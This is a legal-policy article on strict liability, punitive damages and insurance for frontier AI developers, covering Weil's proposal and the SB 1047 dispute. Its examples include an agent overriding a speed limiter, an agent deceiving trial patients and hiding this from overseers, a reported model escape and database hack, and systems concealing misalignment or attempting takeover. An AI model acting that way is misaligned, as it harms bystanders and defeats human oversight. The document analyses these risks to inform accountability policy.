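# Strict liability for AI developers: Gabriel Weil's tort proposal and the dispute over California's SB 1047

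## What is strict liability, and what must someone harmed by AI prove today?

Strict liability is a rule in tort law, which lets people sue for money (damages) when someone harms them. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm must pay even if they took every sensible precaution. Most accidents fall under a different rule, negligence, which also requires the injured person to prove carelessness. American courts have long applied strict liability to a short list of unusually risky activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay for Noema magazine, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should add the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to that list. That same year, opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, likened it to strict liability, and the bill's author replied that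 he had rejected that rule.

### One accident under three rules

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to direct its driverless vans. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. To clear a backlog of deliveries, the agent switches off a van's speed limiter, and the van hits a cyclist. The cyclist has never used the model and has no contract with anyone involved. The delivery company is an obvious defendant, but the cyclist also wants to sue the developer.

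A negligence claim has four elements: the developer owed the cyclist a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused the crash, and the crash caused damage. The cyclist's broken leg counts as damage. Duty is also usually easy to prove when the harm is a physical injury that the developer could foresee. It is harder to prove when another person commits the violence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and had no legal duty to warn anyone.

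The duty of care is also narrow when nobody is physically injured. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent whose developer's carelessness causes it to malfunction and defraud a customer. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, because courts recognise a duty to guard against purely financial loss only in limited circumstances. The same goes for most purely emotional harm.

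The cyclist's biggest problem is probably proving breach, which means a failure to take reasonable care, the precautions a sensible actor would take given the foreseeable risk and the cost of reducing it. The cyclist has to find a test or safeguard that the developer should have used but didn't. Weil thinks that a developer who does all the standard safety training and testing will usually escape liability, even if someone later breaks through the model's safeguards and uses it for a huge scam, and even if the company's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful for victims when the model itself behaves outrageously, for example by urging a child towards suicide, because behaviour that bad suggests carelessness and the plaintiff will likely find enough evidence of it to reach a jury. But finding that evidence costs money, and the uncertainty lowers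 the settlement a plaintiff can expect and may deter some people from suing. The cyclist's case falls between these two examples, because the agent plainly misbehaved but engineers would have to explain what a careful developer would have done to prevent it.

To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the crash would not have happened if the developer had taken the missing precaution, and that the developer's failure to take it is linked closely enough to the crash for a court to hold the developer responsible (lawyers call this proximate cause). If the delivery company had ignored clear instructions to keep a human in control of the speed limiter, the developer would argue that the company's conduct broke the link.

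Strict liability removes the need to prove breach. The cyclist would no longer have to find the missing safeguard, and the developer could not defend itself by pointing to its testing. The cyclist would still have to prove causation, so if the van's brakes had failed for some unrelated reason, the developer would owe nothing. The harm must also come from the danger that justifies the rule. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, for example, strict liability does not apply. And the cyclist would first have to persuade a court that the rule covers the developer's activity.

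Products liability, the rules that make sellers pay for injuries from defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability. The plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. There are three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bottle, and liability for it is truly strict. A design defect affects every unit, and in many states the plaintiff must show that the seller could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, which makes the test close to negligence. Liability for a missing or poor warning also usually depends on what was reasonable.

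Courts adopted strict liability partly because injured people had trouble getting evidence. In *Escola v. Coca Cola*, a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor noted that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. This is even more true of a modern AI model, an enormous array of numbers that even its makers largely cannot interpret. Still, the strictest branch of products liability, which covers manufacturing defects, probably won't help the cyclist. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can properly class a model's bad behaviour as a manufacturing defect, and this seems right, since the problem is in every copy of the model rather than one faulty copy.

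Products liability also depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it leaves out many harms from models that developers use only internally, from stolen models, and from many that developers give away for anyone to download. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database. A victim of such an incident would have trouble identifying anything the developer had sold.

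### Which activities count as abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for risky activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. American courts now call these activities "abnormally dangerous". They often take their test from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow the Restatements, but many do.

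Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) contains six factors for a judge to weigh:

1. whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
2. whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
3. whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
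6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A plaintiff need not establish all six factors, but one alone is rarely enough. Blasting in a city satisfies nearly all of them. Driving a car fails the fourth, regardless of how many people die on the roads, because almost everyone drives.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) has a shorter test with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. The test drops location and value to the community as separate factors. Dropping value to the community could matter a good deal for AI. Under section 520, a developer can argue that its models do so much good that strict liability is inappropriate, but section 20 has no factor that clearly covers that argument.

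Weil argues that frontier AI development meets the test, and other scholars dispute it.

### What the choice of rule changes

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would earn it $60 million after all costs, including every precaution that reasonable care requires. Even with those precautions, the model has a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is the probability times the size of the loss, 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million.

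Under negligence, this developer has breached no duty, so it expects to pay no damages and releases the model for a gain of 60. Outsiders bear an expected loss of 100, which leaves society as a whole worse off by 40. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the 100 itself. Its expected gain becomes 60 − 100 = −40, so it holds the model back until it can make it safer or more valuable. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and strict liability makes the developer internalise it, or bear it itself.

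Negligence and strict liability both give a developer reason to install worthwhile safeguards. If a safeguard costs 5 and removes 20 of expected harm, leaving it out is careless, so a developer under negligence installs it to avoid a lawsuit. A developer under strict liability installs it to save 20 in expected payments. The two rules create different incentives for deciding whether to release the model at all, because courts in negligence cases seldom examine that decision. Weil compares this to a car accident, where the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. If courts did examine the decision to release, a developer could be liable under negligence for the 60/100 release too.

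The example generously assumes that victims can prove causation and that the developer can pay. It also treats the developer's 60 as the whole benefit of the release. If other people gained another 70 that the developer couldn't charge for, the release would be worth making (130 against 100), but strict liability would still stop it. Such benefits are one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence.

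### US law in late 2026

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about what the law should be, but they agree that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Whether products liability also applies depends on whether an AI model is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved that question even for ordinary software.

The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. For months before his death, he had used the company's app, Character A.I., on which users talk with chatbots that play characters. On 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage, before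 any trial, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

On negligence, the judge held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Whether the app was a product was less clear, because Florida's rule gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. The judge drew on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida trial court decision in a case where a Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from ideas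 expressed in it. The judge in *Garcia* likewise treated Character A.I. as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages or to let them exclude indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this distinction nonsensical. He argues that intangible things are never products, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a chatbot, because conversation is most of what the app does. It is less persuasive for the cyclist, whose complaint isn't about anything the agent wrote. *Brookes* looks like the closer precedent for the cyclist's case, and the Florida Supreme Court extended strict products liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

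No higher court will review the *Garcia* ruling. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled, and the court closed the case (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2026 order). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, presents *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis to AI systems. That seems too strong for one trial judge's decision on untested allegations, which no other court has to follow. Courts will have other chances to rule on what AI developers owe the people they harm. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) described eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, all from a single week in October.

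Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. A claimant could prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, that it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings, that the system did not meet an express promise made about it, or that the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it. The bill uses the words "strictly liable" only for the last of these four grounds, on which the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". On every ground, the claimant would also have to prove that the failure or defect was a proximate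 cause of the harm.

Even the bill's strict liability route requires a defect, so AI developers would not be liable in the way a blasting company is. It is also unclear how a "defective condition" differs from a defective design, for which the claimant must normally show a reasonable alternative design. The most useful provision for the cyclist might be the one that lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else. The bill would also help the defrauded customer, because its definition of harm includes financial injury and emotional distress.

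The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk, on its *AI LEAD Act* page, still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. The law firm Leake Andersson, in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, doubted whether the Trump administration would support it, given a December 2025 executive order that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley promoted upcoming legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

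## How would Weil make developers pay for disasters no court could compensate?

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only if the developer could pay the damages. A large AI company could probably pay for the $1 billion accident in the earlier example. Damages for a million deaths would bankrupt it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, it loses nothing more if the disaster gets bigger. Weil calls harm on this scale practically non-compensable, and the risk of causing it an uninsurable risk.

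In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for a court to compensate. The paper proposed charging developers for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate but that could easily have been much worse. Weil calls such a case a warning shot. The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the title under which Ramakrishnan cites it. The core of the scheme seems stable. Harvard's (2026) announcement of a February talk by Weil listed strict liability, insurance that scales with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

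### What the law would have to allow

Weil would start by extending strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and goals that nobody can reliably control. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he called this a fairly modest request because courts would only be adding an activity to a category they already recognise. He still expected them to refuse unless persuaded that AI is that dangerous.

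Courts would also have to take a broad view of what a developer can foresee. A developer can easily foresee that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, might hurt someone, but rarely exactly how. Another problem is that in almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of the life to the person who lost it. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive to claim for their own losses. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

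Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensatory damages to punish or deter, would need a much bigger change in the law. The Second Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves them for outrageous conduct that shows an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil would drop this requirement, so a developer could owe punitive damages without having been careless. Calandrillo (2012) had already argued that the requirement has no economic justification, because a defendant who has escaped liability before needs a larger penalty whether or not its behaviour was shocking. The existing rule may apply to more developers than Weil expects. Ramakrishnan thinks a company would invite a punitive award if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it couldn't reduce the risk.

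Even without the malice requirement, courts would have to base punitive damages on harm that never happened. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, Weil concedes that there is no precedent for this. Courts could apply strict liability to AI alone, but Weil sees no way for them to limit the change in punitive damages to AI, so he thinks legislatures are more likely to make it. With a statute, developers would also know the rule in advance, whereas a court can announce it only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

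Only a legislature could create the insurance requirement. Developers would have to carry liability insurance before training or deploying an advanced system, and the amount of cover would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. Weil (2024) explains in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or investors willing to put up enough capital instead, couldn't deploy the system. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance probably won't work without liability. That seems right, since an insurer has little reason to price a loss that no court would make its customer pay.

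It is unclear how much cover developers could buy. Weil told AXRP that current policies usually top out at about $10 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, that would cover 1,000 deaths. The 2024 paper had put the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion. In the interview, Weil suggested starting with a low limit and letting a developer raise it by proving that it could buy more cover. Compensatory damages would deal with risks below the limit, and punitive damages with those above it.

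The paper also discusses diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would hardly change the developer's incentives, which depend on how much it pays, as long as plaintiffs keep enough to make suing worthwhile.

### How much a plaintiff would receive

In Weil's main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some into taking part, without telling the people who oversee it. Some patients suffer serious side effects and sue. The system's only goal may have been to finish this one trial, but Weil argues that the people who trained and deployed it couldn't have been confident of that beforehand. A system with broader goals might have hidden its misalignment until it could do far more damage.

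In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a follow-up to the summary, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected non-compensable harm from the developer's conduct, or the probability of each possible disaster times its size, added together.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
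- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct, which makes CP/CT the plaintiff's share.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 10/50, or 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

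Suppose that deploying the drug-trial system carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. At $10 million a life, N is 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million, or $80 billion. Suppose also that the compensable harm comes to $100 million, that one patient suffered $2 million of it, and that this patient's injury has 1.5 times the average elasticity. The patient's punitive award is:

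S = $80 billion × (2/100) × 1.5 = $2.4 billion

This is 1,200 times the compensatory award. Patients whose injuries have below-average elasticity would receive proportionately less. The awards add up to N if EA weights each injury by its size.

The elasticities therefore affect only how much of the money each plaintiff gets. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.01, EP/EA would still equal 1 for everyone and the developer would still owe $80 billion, even though preventing those injuries would barely reduce the risk of extinction. Weil wants punitive damages only where precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, so a court would have to test for that separately.

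### Harm expected or harm done

The post defines CT as expected harm but then suggests a court could measure it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. Weil's example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* has the same effect as using actual harm. In it, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is therefore $2 billion, and Weil divides all of it among the 100 patients, at $20 million each.

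The two measures can produce very different bills. Suppose that at deployment the drug-trial system had a 1% chance of doing $100 million of compensable harm and a 99% chance of doing none, with N still at $80 billion and equal elasticities for all the patients. Weil doesn't work through this case, but the arithmetic is short:

| How the court measures CT | CT | Punitive bill after a warning shot | Expected punitive bill at deployment |
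|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $100 million | $80 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Harm expected at deployment | $1 million | $8 trillion | $80 billion, if the developer could pay |

If the court bases damages on actual harm, the developer expects to pay for only a hundredth of the uninsurable risk it created. If the court bases them on expected harm, the developer in theory expects to pay for all of that risk, but no company could pay $8 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion would face a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion, which is an eighth of the uninsurable risk.

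Expected harm fits better with the usual economic rule for punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them only to make up for an injurer's significant chance of escaping liability. If a polluter pays for only one spill in four, its total damages for that spill should be four times the harm. Likewise, a developer that pays for its uninsurable risk in only one deployment out of 100 should pay 100 times N, which gives the same $8 trillion. Weil is stretching the rule, though, because the polluter's other three spills happened and the uninsurable disaster did not.

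The expected-harm measure also gives developers better reasons to take precautions. Under the actual-harm measure, halving the chance of a warning shot halves a developer's expected punitive damages, even if the risk of extinction stays the same. Under the expected-harm measure, halving that chance doubles the award, so expected damages fall only if the developer also reduces N. Weil claims in his post that the formula works this second way, so expected harm is probably the better reading.

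### Rare or suppressed warning shots

An $8 trillion award would be too large to pay, which is the problem the scheme was supposed to solve. Awards stay payable only if there are many warning shots to spread N across. In the Noema essay, Weil estimates that with 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can address catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks.

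Extinction is a very demanding case for Weil's rule. Valuing 8 billion deaths at $10 million each puts the harm at $80 quadrillion. If a court could collect at most $1 trillion, the rule requires a warning shot to be 80,000 times as likely as extinction. For a system with a one-in-a-million extinction risk, that means an 8% chance of a warning shot. If a court could collect at most $10 billion, even a certain warning shot wouldn't be enough, because the expected harm from extinction alone is $80 billion. The scheme looks much more workable for a $100 billion disaster.

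Filan worried that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with few cases in between. Weil replied that some systems will have narrow goals and won't mind getting caught, and that others will try to take over and fail. For example, a system might scam people online to gather resources, then be shut down. Weil added that developers need only expect warning shots, so in principle the threat of damages could work even if no court ever awarded them. But Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the mechanism fails for any uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce warning shots. The Noema essay suggests that government approval of new models, similar to drug approval, might be necessary in that case.

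Developers might also eliminate warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely, for instance by training a model out of the clumsy deceptions that people notice. Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answered that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity. That would usefully direct money towards the most informative cases, but it can't help if a developer has eliminated all of them.

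### Juries and the Constitution

A jury would have to estimate N, the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil proposes basing the estimate on safety evaluations of the system. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, and the probability that it would take it if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the harm, then adding the results for all the routes, gives a minimum value for N. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, so the warning shot, which came later, can't simply raise it.

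Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates of the risk to be ad hoc and highly variable, and suspects that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering after listening to rival experts, and that rough estimates are good enough if they aren't consistently too high or too low. He adds that regulators must estimate the same risk earlier and with less information.

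The comparison with regulators is fair, but juries' errors probably won't average out. If one jury puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, N goes from $80 billion to $80 trillion. A developer would pay all of an award that was too low but would go bankrupt before paying all of one that was too high, so developers would pay too little on average even if juries were unbiased.

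The US Supreme Court is a more immediate obstacle, because it reads the Constitution's guarantee of due process as limiting punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it threw out a $2 million punitive award to a car buyer whose compensatory damages were $4,000, a ratio of 500 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio is 1,200 to 1 in the drug-trial calculation and 200 to 1 in Weil's own example. *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2008) suggested that rigorous analysis of the actual harm may be defendants' best defence against punitive awards. Under Weil's formula, they would fight even harder over compensatory damages, since each dollar awarded to the patient in the drug-trial example would add $1,200 in punitive damages.

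*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be an even bigger obstacle. The Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't parties to the case. Courts may consider potential harm, but the Court said this means harm the defendant's conduct could have caused the plaintiff. Almost all of N is potential harm to other people. The patient's own share of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth one millionth of $10 million, or $10.

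Weil answers that some precedents support high multiples, and that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern about giving defendants fair notice. A statute would clearly help with notice, but it is much less clear that it would let one patient collect for a risk to everyone else.

### Developers who don't believe in the risk

The threat of punitive damages will do little to deter a developer whose leaders think catastrophe is practically impossible. Weil accepted this point on AXRP, naming Meta and its then chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as an example. His insurance requirement addresses this problem because the developer would also have to convince an insurer that its risks are low, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates risks. The insurance would have to cover punitive damages, which some states, including California, don't allow insurers to pay, so a legislature that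 adopted Weil's scheme would need to change that rule too. If developers, insurers and everyone else believe that a dangerous system is safe, Weil doesn't think any policy short of a ban would stop its release.

### A checklist or a state insurer

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme before Weil, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly and escapes its owners' control. Hanson also wanted strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages for near misses, but with a formula that doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of disaster:

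D = (M + H) × F^k

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1. The exponent k (Hanson writes N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, large changes in values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and the drug-trial system caused $100 million of harm, with three of the conditions contributing. Its developer would owe $110 million × 8, or $880 million. If all eight contributed, the developer would owe about $28 billion.

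Weil objects that Hanson's formula is fairly arbitrary, that it gives every condition equal weight, and that many of the conditions aren't yes-or-no questions. Juries would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". But Hanson's formula would be much easier to apply and predict than Weil's. Weil says a legislature could reasonably impose a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well enough.

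Trout would replace lawsuits with government insurance for uninsurable risks. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. To set the fees, the government would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely they are. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers, and would earn more if their own estimate proved more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most other experts are honest. A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its own fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

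Because developers would pay before anything went wrong, this plan doesn't depend on warning shots or enormous verdicts, but it does require a good estimate of the risk before deployment. Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI development because, he argues, nobody can yet measure a system's danger reliably in advance, and two models of the same size can carry very different risks. Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, which could leave a careful developer paying as much as a careless one unless the survey results distinguish them.

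## Did SB 1047 impose strict liability?

Much of Weil's proposal requires legislation, and in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the same companies and many of the same disasters. The bill did not impose strict liability. Its final text required developers to take reasonable care, and Weil criticised an earlier version for not going further. But the bill made developers responsible for some harm that other people might do with their models, and it left them unsure how much care would be enough. Much of the opposition was about those two features.

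Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Wiener accepted several rounds of amendments, the last in August, and both chambers passed the final version at the end of that month. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### How the text changed

The table compares the 16 April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* with the final 2024 version. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data.

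| | 16 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Main duty | Adopt a safety protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against dangerous capabilities or the harm they could do | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
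| Ban on release | If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remains | If there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| Critical harm | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's autonomous crimes; comparable threats | The same, plus mass casualties from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, but not harm from information that is publicly available anyway |
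| Who could sue | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| When | After any violation, but injunctions only for harm or an imminent risk to public safety | After any violation, but fines on developers for safety violations only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety |
| Penalties | Damages, punitive damages, shutdown orders, and fines of up to 10% of the model's non-labour development cost (30% for repeat violations) | Damages, punitive damages, injunctions, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training (30% for repeat violations) |

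Under the April text, a developer could also claim a limited duty exemption from most of these duties by reasonably excluding the possibility that its model had a dangerous capability or came close to having one. An Assembly committee removed the exemption in June.

The most important change for strict liability replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) noted. "Reasonable assurance" is less familiar in tort law, and a court could have read it as setting a standard for how safe the model turned out to be.

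The fines were small compared with the harms the bill addressed. A developer that spent $100 million on computing power would have owed at most $10 million in fines for a first violation, though the Attorney General could also have sought damages. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave a figure of $50,000, but the final text applied that limit to cloud-computing operators and auditors.

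### The accusation and Wiener's denial

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce came closest to calling the bill strict liability. In an August 2024 *Floor Alert*, the coalition asked legislators to imagine a law requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody could use their engines to build a dangerous car. The designers would be "automatically liable for any resulting harm" even if the engine had no defect. The coalition didn't use the words "strict liability", but it described a form of it that is harsher than products liability, which requires a defect.

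In the same document, the coalition complained that "reasonable care" was too vague a standard. But a developer that can defend itself by showing it took reasonable care isn't automatically liable. The two complaints are consistent only if no amount of care could be enough. The coalition hinted at this when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't completely rule out a disaster caused by someone else.

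Other critics opposed holding developers liable for other people's conduct. In June, a group of think tanks warned that developers would face liability "for actions beyond their control" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that developers would be liable for the "downstream use or modification" of their models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, argued that no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause $500 million of damage.

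Open-source developers had the most to fear, because they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and can't control what happens to the copies. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas, of the Foundation for American Innovation, on their "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports a similar complaint from the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM.

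A third group of critics thought the standards were too unclear to follow. The startup founder Chris Lengerich asked Bloomberg Law how anyone could know that "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years" would agree with a developer's view of the risks. The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), called the standards "exceedingly ambiguous".

Wiener had denied the charge of strict liability well before the coalition made its engine comparison. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, Wiener (2024) listed "automatic liability for damage caused" among the ideas he had rejected, along with developer licences and lawsuits by members of the public. In a July interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper, he said of strict liability: "That's the rule for most product liability. I rejected that." He exaggerated how strict products liability is, but he clearly did not intend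 to impose strict liability.

Wiener also claimed that the bill created much less liability than existing law. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and only the Attorney General could enforce its safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that software developers' existing liability is limited, because contracts with users often prevent negligence claims for financial loss. It added that fines and shutdown orders went "well beyond existing tort law".

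The firm was right about the fines and shutdown orders, which an ordinary injured plaintiff can't expect to win. Its point about contracts is weaker, because a bystander injured by someone else's use of a model has no contract with the developer.

In his July letter, Wiener wrongly claimed that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from two weeks earlier, listed remedies for an imminent risk to public safety as well as for actual harm. The bill's final text also allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a violation before anyone was hurt.

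### A careful developer and a stranger's weapon

Suppose a developer trains a $200 million model. Before publishing the weights, it tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, pays outside experts to try to strip out the safeguards, and fixes the problems they find. A stranger then downloads the model, spends $200,000 fine-tuning it on data about dangerous viruses, and uses it to make a weapon that kills thousands of people.

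Under the final text, the deaths would be a critical harm if the developer's model materially enabled them. But the Attorney General could sue only over a violation, and causing a critical harm wasn't itself a violation. The developer had to take reasonable care in designing its tests and safeguards. Because it did so in this example, it would probably owe nothing.

The developer's biggest worry would be section 22603(c), the ban on releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban doesn't mention care, so read literally, it could apply to a developer whose careful tests had missed a serious danger, which would be liability without fault. A court probably wouldn't read it that way. Negligence law normally judges whether a risk was unreasonable by what a sensible person could have foreseen at the time, and the bill's enforcement section refers to "reasonable care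 as required in Section 22603" without making an exception for the ban. Still, the legislature could have removed the doubt by limiting the ban to risks the developer knew or should have known about.

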